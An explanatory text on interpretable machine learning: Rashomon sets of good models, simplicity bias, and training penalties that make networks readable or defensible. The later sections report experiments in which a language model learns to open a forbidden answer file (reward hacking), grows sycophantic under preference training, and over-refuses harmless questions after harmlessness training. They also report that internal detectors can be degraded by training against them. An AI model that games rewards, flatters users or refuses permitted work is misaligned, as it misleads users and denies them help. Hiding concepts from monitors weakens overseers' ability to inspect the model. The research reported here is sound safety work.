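Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this route. When they added noise to four datasets, validation tended to select shallower trees. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the trees got deeper or the linear models used more features. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of a fixed maximum depth rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these, without tight mathematical bounds.

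The source of the noise matters. If it comes from events nobody could foresee, a simple model that matches a complicated one is just as good for the purpose. But if clerks recorded outcomes wrongly, the same calculation understates the simple model's disadvantage, and the lender's 2-point gap above would really be 4 points.

### Listing every good tree

For decision trees, software can list the Rashomon set and let people search it, but the number of candidate trees makes this difficult. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees of depth 4 for data with only 20 yes-or-no features.

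These algorithms usually count leaves as well as errors. For a tree $t$ with $|t|$ leaves, the objective is

$$\text{errors}(t) + \gamma\,|t|$$

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and a tree's objective increases by 1 for each error and by 20 for each leaf. The best tree has 4 leaves and 180 errors, so its objective is 260. With a margin of 3%, the set includes every tree with an objective of at most 267.8. A 3-leaf tree with 207 errors has an objective of 267, so it qualifies, although its error rate is 2.7 percentage points higher than the best tree's. Anyone choosing from the set therefore needs to check the error rates separately.

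*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set for small trees on real datasets. It avoids building most trees by proving that whole regions of the search space contain no good ones. For example, if every tree that starts with a particular question must score at least 270 points for errors and leaves, the software can discard all of them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point.

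PRAXIS, the algorithm by Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of completeness in exchange for speed. At each question it does the following:

1. Use a quick method to build a reasonable tree for each of the two branches, and add up their objectives.
2. If the total exceeds the budget, discard the question.
3. Otherwise, subtract the right branch's figure from the budget, and search the left branch for all trees that fit within what remains.
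4. Search the right branch in the same way, using the best result from the left, and repeat if either search frees up more budget.

Suppose the budget is 267 and the quick results for the two branches are 120 and 140. Their total of 260 is within the budget, so PRAXIS keeps the question. The left branch gets a budget of $267 - 140 = 127$. If the search finds a left branch that scores only 115, the right branch gets $267 - 115 = 152$. PRAXIS can miss a good tree when the quick method does badly. If the quick results were 130 and 140, their total of 270 would exceed the budget, and PRAXIS would drop the question even if better branches existed with a total of 265.

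On datasets where a complete list of the good trees was available for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. On a dataset of 30,000 credit customers with 225 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 26 seconds and SORTeD took about 18 hours. TreeFARMS did not finish within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

Most of these algorithms first convert a number such as income into a few yes-or-no questions, such as "above $40,000?", and their lists are complete only for trees built from those questions. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with the original numbers and shows that a coarse conversion can miss many good trees, and even important features. A lender might then wrongly conclude that every accurate tree uses a suspect feature.

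### Choosing between three credit models

Once the candidates have scores, a lender can apply a simple rule:

1. Fix the margin before looking at the results.
2. Discard every model whose error exceeds the best model's by more than the margin.
3. Drop any model that relies on an indefensible pattern.
4. Take the least opaque of those that remain.

Suppose a lender has three models and measures their opacity by description length. One of them, a decision tree, uses the applicant's postcode, which is a close proxy for race in this lender's area.

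| Model | Error on new applicants | Indefensible pattern | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 small trees that vote | 18.0% | None found | 60,000 bits |
| One tree with five leaves | 18.4% | Postcode | 60 bits |
| Points for six factors | 18.9% | None found | 150 bits |

With a margin of 1 percentage point, all three models pass step 2. The lender drops the single tree because of the postcode and takes the points model, which is far shorter than the 300 trees. With a margin of half a percentage point, the points model fails step 2 because it makes 9 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants than the 300 trees, so the lender takes the 300 trees. The margin is a judgement about how many extra errors to accept for a readable model.

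The margin also has to allow for chance. If the test set has 2,000 applicants and the two models disagree about 200 of them, the standard error of the difference in their error rates is about 0.7 points. The measured gap of 0.9 could easily be due to chance, so a half-point margin would be too strict for a test this small.

An average also doesn't show which applicants the errors affect. If all the extra errors fall on a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, that group's error rate rises by 9 points. The lender should therefore apply the margin to each group as well as to the average.

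The chosen model will refuse some applicants whom another, equally accurate model would accept. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) look for ways to use the freedom to choose among such models while answering the doubts it raises about whether decisions are justified. A rule written down in advance gives the lender a reason for its choice that doesn't depend on any particular applicant, and makes it harder for the lender to search for a model that gives the answers it wanted.

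### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

If readable models were always much less accurate, none would pass step 2. Work on Rashomon sets supplies much of the evidence for Cynthia Rudin's view that black-box models are rarely necessary for tables of meaningful variables. Boner and colleagues report that trees with 4 or 5 leaves match the accuracy of black-box models on four credit datasets, and that trees with 5 to 10 leaves do so on four datasets about reoffending.

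Other groups have found something similar. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. But in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported a large pretrained network that beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A tree that matched the best black box a few years ago may not match this network, so a lender has to compare the two on its own data.

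Accurate interpretable models are harder to build for images and text. No one has built a decision tree that can hold a conversation, for example. In 2019 Brendel and Bethge built an image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of a photograph, so it is easy to see which patches mattered. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right class was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The classifier still uses a deep network to process each patch. For text, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built *Infini-gram*, which predicts the next token by finding the longest matching passage in a collection of 5 trillion tokens. Each prediction comes with the passages behind it, but only 47% of the predictions are right, and the model depends on a very large collection.

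The argument from noise helps explain the difference. People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a horse, so $\rho$ is close to zero and the penalty on complexity hardly grows. A single pixel also means very little on its own, unlike a missed payment.

Rudin's claim is narrower than some people assume. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies it particularly to tabular data with noisy outcomes. For computer vision, the abstract of her talk *Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?* mentions deep networks that reason by comparison with past cases. These networks are meant to be interpretable but are not small.

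For a lender, the evidence is strong enough that anyone proposing a black box should have to show what it gains. For images and text, the choice is mostly among large networks. Choosing a more accurate network may still mean choosing a less interpretable one, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that the more accurate of 835 vision models tended to have less interpretable units.

### When the simplest pattern is the wrong one

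Among models that pass the other tests, the rule favors simpler ones. But a shortcut is often simpler than the feature the model is meant to learn. A chest drain is a dense tube with a sharp outline, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line, so the drain is probably easier for a network to learn.

Networks have a strong tendency to take the easy option. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made artificial data in which several features each predicted the label. For the simplest feature, one threshold separated the two classes. For the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. The researchers then randomized one kind of feature at a time in the test data:

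| What they randomized | Ranking score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| The simplest feature | 0.5, the same as guessing |
| All the complicated features | 1.0, a perfect score |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. This happened with three types of network, and adding more complicated features did not change it.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets because features are hard to define in natural ones. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than modern ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's cases are more complex for the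 model.

Simplicity bias affects selection in two ways. Most of the candidates may rely on the same shortcut because training favoured it in all of them, and choosing the simplest candidate then favours that shortcut again.

The margin can exclude a defensible model before anyone checks which models are defensible. In the hospital archive described earlier, the classifier that looked only for drains was right for 98% of patients and the lung-edge classifier for 90%. With a margin of 1 or even 5 percentage points, the hospital would discard the lung-edge classifier at step 2. It would then drop the drain classifier at step 3 and have no model left.

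A safer order is to drop the indefensible models first, then measure the margin from the best remaining model. This takes more work, because the hospital has to scan every candidate. The hospital could also compare worst-group accuracy from the start, but only if it already has drain labels.

### Simplicity is not evidence of accuracy

People sometimes defend a preference for simple models with Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary. Pedro Domingos argues that this defense confuses two claims. He accepts that when two models do equally well on new cases, the simpler one is preferable, because simplicity is valuable in itself. He rejects the claim that when two models do equally well on their training data, the simpler one will probably do better on new cases.

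A standard statistical bound shows why. Suppose someone fixes $m$ models in advance and tests them on $n$ cases. With 95% probability, no model's true error exceeds its measured error by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 cases, this is 2.7 percentage points for one model and 5.0 for a thousand. The formula depends on the number of models but not their size, so a thousand very large trees have the same guarantee as a thousand one-question rules. Restricting a search to simple models still often helps, partly because there are fewer of them to try.

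Philosophers also have not settled how to measure simplicity objectively or whether simpler theories are more likely to be true, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*. The lender can apply the selection rule without answering these questions, provided it measures error on new applicants. The rule favors the points model because clerks and applicants can read it.

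### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Domingos argues in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that the expected error of a model depends on the search that found it. The same tree deserves more trust if it was the only one tested than if it was the best of a million, because the best of a million is more likely to have scored well by luck. Domingos reports that taking the search into account made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate.

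The problem applies to opacity scores as well as error rates. Suppose 100 models all have a true opacity of 0.60, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 scores will be about 0.47 on average. A hospital that picked that model would think it was unusually clear, but a second score would probably be near 0.60. Models in a Rashomon set are often similar, so their errors tend to be correlated, which makes the effect smaller. It is still a serious concern for explanation scores, because van der Ben and colleagues found that these changed a lot from one draw of excerpts to the next.

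Missed faults are more dangerous, because selection and simplicity bias both favor the faulty models. Suppose 100 X-ray classifiers fall within the margin and 90 of them rely on the drain. A scan rejects 80% of these and none of the other 10, leaving 18 drain classifiers and 10 sound ones. Choosing among the 28 at random would give the hospital a drain classifier 64% of the time, but choosing the least opaque model would give it one every time if the drain classifiers are also the simplest.

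The remedy is to test the chosen model again on data that wasn't used to choose it, preferably from patients who have not yet been treated. If the model fails, the hospital needs new patients to test the next one. Otherwise it is again choosing among models by their scores on the same data, and it will eventually find one that passes by luck.

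## Training a model to score better

Choosing among trained models works only if at least one of them is good. If every classifier a hospital trains on its archive relies on the chest drain, no selection rule will help. A developer can instead build a score into training, so that each step pushes the model towards patterns people can understand or justify.

### A second term in the objective

Most of these methods add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

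$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is its loss on the task, and $P$ is a number that grows as the model becomes more opaque or relies more on something it shouldn't. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a one-unit reduction in $P$. Suppose one lending model gets 18.0% of applicants wrong and takes 40 yes-or-no questions to explain, while a shorter model gets 18.9% wrong and takes 10 questions. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 percentage points per question, the totals are 18.4 and 19.0, so the more accurate model scores better. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are 22.0 and 19.9, so the shorter model scores better, and the two totals are equal when $\lambda$ is 0.03.

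If $\lambda$ is very large, training effectively ignores the task. For example, a model that refuses everybody can be explained without any questions, so it has a perfect score. Developers therefore usually train models with several values of $\lambda$ and compare them.

Many opacity scores can't serve as $P$ directly. A slight change to a weight usually has no effect on a score such as the number of leaves in a tree, so the score doesn't show how to adjust the weights during training. Asking people to rate the model after every step would be far too slow.

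### Networks that behave like small trees

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, found a way around this for average path length, the average number of questions a decision tree asks. They called the method tree regularisation. To score a network, the software does the following:

1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no answers.
2. Grow a decision tree that reproduces those answers, and prune it.
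3. Calculate the tree's average path length, $\Omega(W)$, where $W$ is the network's weights.

$\Omega$ has the same problem as a count of leaves, because growing a tree involves all-or-nothing choices. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to estimate the path length from the weights of the main one. Its training data are $J$ earlier sets of weights, $W_1$ to $W_J$, whose true path lengths the software has already calculated. It learns by minimising

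$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j)\big)^2$$

plus a small penalty on its own weights. The estimate $\hat\Omega$ changes smoothly, so it can take the place of $P$. On real data, 100 sets of weights were typically enough. The researchers added some random sets at the start, when there were few to learn from, and later dropped old ones that no longer resembled the current network.

They tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The networks predicted outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator. Among networks that a short tree could imitate, with path lengths of 2 to 10, the tree-regularised ones scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher on the ranking scale than those trained with the usual penalties on weight size. The tree-regularised networks also usually did better than trees of similar length trained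 directly on the data. On a speech dataset, the method lengthened training by only about 4%.

A sepsis specialist then read two of the trees. The tree for ventilators used measures of breathing, which he found sensible. The tree for deaths predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The penalty had made the network easier to understand, which let a doctor see that part of it was hard to justify.

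The doctor read the tree, but the network makes the predictions. Their predictions matched on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome. The match was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the predictions differed for 19% of patients. A hospital could avoid this mismatch by using the tree itself. For deaths in hospital, that would reduce accuracy by at most 19 percentage points, because only the patients with differing predictions can affect the gap in accuracy.

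A single short tree may poorly approximate a network that handles different kinds of patient differently. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) extends the method by using a separate small tree for each of several contexts that people define in advance, such as hospital wards. Neither version solves the problem of unreadable inputs, since even a short tree is no help to a radiologist if it splits on individual pixels.

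### Designs that favour readable parts

A developer can also change the design of a network so that readable units come more naturally. In 2022, Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* described such a change for language models. It replaces the function that each neuron applies to its input with one called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is large for a neuron that is much more active than the others in its layer and small for the rest. In a layer with four neurons, if a feature gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0, that neuron's output is 3.79, so the feature passes through almost unchanged. If the feature is instead spread over all four neurons with an input of 2 each, each output is only 0.5, so the feature comes through much more weakly than when it has a neuron to itself.

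The researchers showed people neurons from both kinds of model in random order, without telling them which was which. The share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear meaning rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The change caused little or no loss of performance. However, the researchers also found signs that SoLU hides some of the features spread over many neurons, so part of what the model had learned may have become harder to find. The following year, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

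Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, tried to get specialised units without changing the finished model. During training, extra weights select the $k$ units in each group that matter most for the current text, and the software switches off the others. The training objective adds the model's loss with everything switched on to its loss with only the selected units:

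$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{full}} + L_{\text{selected}}$$

The model has to work both in full and with most of it missing. After training, the developer removes the extra weights, leaving an ordinary transformer.

Ferrao and colleagues trained small models of about 3 million weights on simple children's stories. They then used software to find the circuit (the set of connections) that completes sentences such as "Tom and Mary went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to". These results are for the version that selects units separately in each layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

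| Units kept ($k$) | Connections in the circuit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary training) | 79 | 5.73 |
| 8 | 36 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 30 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 54 | 6.55 |
| 1 | 36 | 6.58 |

The circuits got smaller, but their size has no steady relationship with $k$, which suggests that chance plays a large part. All the self-ablating models, including those that select units across the whole network, were also worse at prediction, with perplexity 13% to 22% higher. A weaker model might have a smaller circuit anyway, so a comparison with an ordinary model of equal perplexity would have been more informative.

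In the one model where Ferrao and colleagues scored every neuron, the average explanation score rose from 0.41 to 0.46. They were surprised that their models were less sparse overall than the ordinary one. But their measure adds up the sizes of the weights, so it can rise when existing connections get stronger.

### Setting almost every weight to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. This method uses a fixed limit instead of a penalty, so the developer chooses the number of nonzero weights rather than $\lambda$.

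To measure opacity, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, software looks for the smallest circuit that still performs well when everything outside it is frozen at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which shows that the model depended on it.

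One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing one has to match the opening one. The model does it in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the network, an attention head uses the neuron that detects quotation marks to find the opening mark, then copies the value for its type to the place where the text ends.

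The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without starting from the task.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so if this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers found this error, and long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. They got the first model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. These results are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted behaviour that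 nobody had looked for.

Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one. Some units in the more complicated circuits still had several functions. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, too many to trace easily without knowing the task.

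Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The researchers had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and do not expect them to match the most capable models.

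They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

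*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. That is fair, but a model with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights would score 99.9% even if nobody could explain any of the others, so the figure for non-zero weights is more useful.

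### Penalising the wrong reasons

None of these methods would stop a classifier from using chest drains. A drain detector is simple, so a penalty on opacity might even encourage this. A penalty meant to make a model defensible has to target what the model relies on.

Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed an early version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Somebody marks the parts of each input that should not matter, such as the pixels that show a drain. The penalty then measures how sensitive the output is to those parts:

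$$P = \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \right)^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ of example $n$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. A forbidden pixel adds nothing to the penalty if changing it slightly would not change the probabilities.

Marking pixels in thousands of X-rays is slow, and it is impossible for a concept like a patient's sex, which affects the whole image. Fel and colleagues also point out a flaw in penalties that use the gradient of the loss. In a simple linear model, this gradient is the prediction error times the weight on the forbidden concept. Once the model fits its training data perfectly, the error and the penalty are both zero, even if the model relies only on the forbidden concept.

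Their own method, Mechanistic Shaping, works on concepts inside the network. They start from a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

$R$ is the task loss, $\omega$ measures how far the model breaks a rule, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest violation the developer will tolerate. In practice, the developer minimises $R + \lambda\omega$, the same form as before. No particular $\lambda$ guarantees that $\omega$ ends up below $\varepsilon$, so the developer has to check that it does.

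For a rule against relying on a concept, $\omega$ is the average squared attribution:

$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{v})^2\big], \qquad \text{for example}\quad \nu(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{v}) = \langle \nabla s(\mathbf{z}), \mathbf{v}\rangle\,\langle \mathbf{z}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation at some layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction that represents the concept, and $s$ is the output score. The attribution is the output's sensitivity to the concept multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. In the invented classifier, a drain with activation 3.0 and weight 0.4 had an attribution of 1.2, so that X-ray adds $1.2^2 = 1.44$ to the sum before averaging. Halving the weight would cut this to 0.36. The attributions are squared because a concept might raise the score in some images and lower it in others, and plain attributions would cancel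 out.

This product can also fall because the network stops encoding drains, which is more than the rule requires. A penalty on the sensitivity alone doesn't directly reward this. Fel and colleagues tried seven versions of the attribution. They proved that all seven favour the same solutions in a simple linear case, but the versions behaved differently in deep networks.

### Birds and backgrounds

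Waterbirds is a standard test for spurious patterns, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Fel and colleagues built the hardest version, in which all 2,066 training images show landbirds over land or waterbirds over water, so the labels don't indicate whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds. The test images show every bird over both land and water.

With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers applied the penalties to the network's last layer and let training adjust the whole network, this accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

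The missing information came from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gave the background direction, $\mathbf{v}$, which the software recalculated every 100 steps as the network changed. In a test with most of the network fixed, this direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction used by a classifier trained to detect backgrounds. A classifier may use whatever direction separates the two groups most cleanly, and this can differ from the direction in which activations move when the background changes.

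Pairs like these are easy to make for bird images but hard to get elsewhere. A hospital can't take the same X-ray with and without a drain, and by the time a second image shows the drain, the lung may have started to recover. The CheXpert experiment described earlier had no such pairs, and its gains in worst-group accuracy were smaller.

Rules can also depend on context. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier of springer spaniels to rely on the dog's tongue when it is visible and on the ears otherwise, and heatmaps suggested that the classifier did so. A lender or hospital could need conditional rules too, because a characteristic that is a fair reason for one decision may be illegal to use in another.

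### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fel and colleagues studied a case in which it appears during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a late stage of training. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions, told it its answer was wrong, and counted how often it gave in.

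Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of about 125,000 training pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Another language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. A larger, more sycophantic model had written most of the preferred answers and a much smaller model the rejected ones, so the sycophancy may come from the overall contrast between the two models' answers.

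The penalty used a direction calculated from the model's own conversations. The direction is the difference between the average activations in conversations where the model abandoned a correct answer (2,217 in one run) and those where it kept one (2,489 in the same run). Training then penalised the model for preferring an answer because of activity along that direction.

The penalty kept sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter model close to its level before DPO, while the model still made the usual gains on six benchmarks. Filtering and several other methods reduced sycophancy only by giving up a matching share of what the model learned from DPO. The penalty also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with similar values of $\lambda$. The evidence is weaker for the 32-billion-parameter model, because DPO raised its sycophancy less and the measurements were noisier.

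Only some versions of the penalty worked. The one that multiplies sensitivity by activity did best, while others that had done well on Waterbirds failed here. The test also covers only one kind of sycophancy, so a model that stands by its answers to exam questions might still flatter a user about a bad business plan.

### When the score becomes the target

A low path length is evidence that a network is simple, but the evidence is weaker if the network was trained to have a low path length, because training may have lowered the number without making the network simpler. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

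Suppose a developer trains a network to have high explanation scores. One small change to the weights would make a unit clearer on all text and raise its score by 0.02. Another would only make the excerpts that activate it most more alike, but would raise the score by 0.05. If both changes reduce task performance equally, training favours the second, even though the unit's ordinary activity remains as confusing as before. Training can create new errors in the score gradually, over thousands of steps, whereas choosing the best of 100 finished models can exploit only existing ones.

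Fel and colleagues trained two language models to avoid harmful answers, using a score from inside the network as the reward. On one benchmark, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, which was better than the other methods they tried. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of harmless questions, up from about 2% before training. When training continued for longer, the models gave moralising lectures or repeated refusals, which scored very well on harmlessness but were useless as answers.

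Training can also make the original detector unreliable, because a concept can persist in a form the detector misses. An inspector who relied on that detector would wrongly conclude that the model had dropped the concept.

### How well the detectors still worked

Fel and colleagues measured this by running the original detector on the trained model and then fitting a new detector. In one experiment, a language model solved number puzzles and was told not to open a file containing the answer. Ordinary training by trial and reward raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Subtracting a detector's score from the reward almost eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly.

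The developer can use the score only as a deduction from the reward, or can also let training adjust the activations that the detector reads. The model's behaviour improved either way, but the detectors fared very differently. In this table, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Concept and method | Original detector, before | Original detector, after | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, attribution penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
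| Opening the file, reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the file, activations adjusted too | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, activations adjusted directly | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

For harmful answers, using the same detector's score only as a reward kept the original detector at 0.84 to 0.86. This is therefore fairly clearly the safer choice in these experiments, although most of the harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

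Longer training can make the problem worse. After 400 steps of direct training against the original harmfulness detector, that detector scored 0.30 on one model, which is worse than guessing because it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A new detector still scored at least 0.83.

The Waterbirds results depended on which layer the penalty acted on. When it acted on a middle layer, the original background detector still scored at least 0.98 with every version. When it acted on the last layer, the original detector performed close to chance with the most accurate versions, and a new, more flexible detector also failed. In those versions, the network had probably stopped encoding the background at that layer.

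Fel and colleagues conclude that the concepts mostly stayed readable in the runs they tested. They leave open whether this holds for the largest models and much longer training.

### Checking a model trained on its own score

The simplest safeguard is to keep some scores out of training. A developer who penalises path length can ask doctors to predict the network's answers, and one who trains on explanation scores can test the units with a different judge and randomly drawn text. Wu and colleagues made a similar check when they compared the tree with the network on new patients. The held-out score has to measure the same quality in a different way, or it will have the training score's weaknesses.

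A held-out score becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to pick $\lambda$, just as it does when used to choose among finished models. Somebody should therefore save at least one test until every choice is final.

Another safeguard is to fit new detectors to the finished model, using fresh labelled examples. Fel and colleagues recommend doing this in stages. An inspector first reuses the old detector, then fits a new one of the same kind, then a more flexible one, and then tries other layers. The last resort is a separate model that reads only the inputs and outputs. It can reveal bad behaviour but not what the trained model encodes.

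Detectors show only whether the model still encodes the concept, so the inspector also has to test reliance by changing the concept and watching the output. For a classifier trained not to use drains, the results could be read like this:

| Old detector finds drains | New detector finds drains | Adding a drain changes the output | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The penalty worked, and the old detector is still usable |
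| No | Yes | No | The penalty worked, but the old detector needs replacing |
| No | Yes | Yes | The penalty failed, and the old detector hid the failure |
| No | No | Yes | The penalty failed, and neither detector can be trusted |
| No | No | No | The model has probably stopped encoding drains at that layer |

Behavioural tests are most informative in situations that training didn't cover. Fel and colleagues gave the models trained on number puzzles some chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the solution. The original model opened the file in 30% of games, and the one trained only to solve number puzzles opened it in 99%. The models trained with an internal score opened it in at most 0.4%. This is good evidence that they had learned something broader than avoiding one particular file, although both tests offered the same kind of shortcut.
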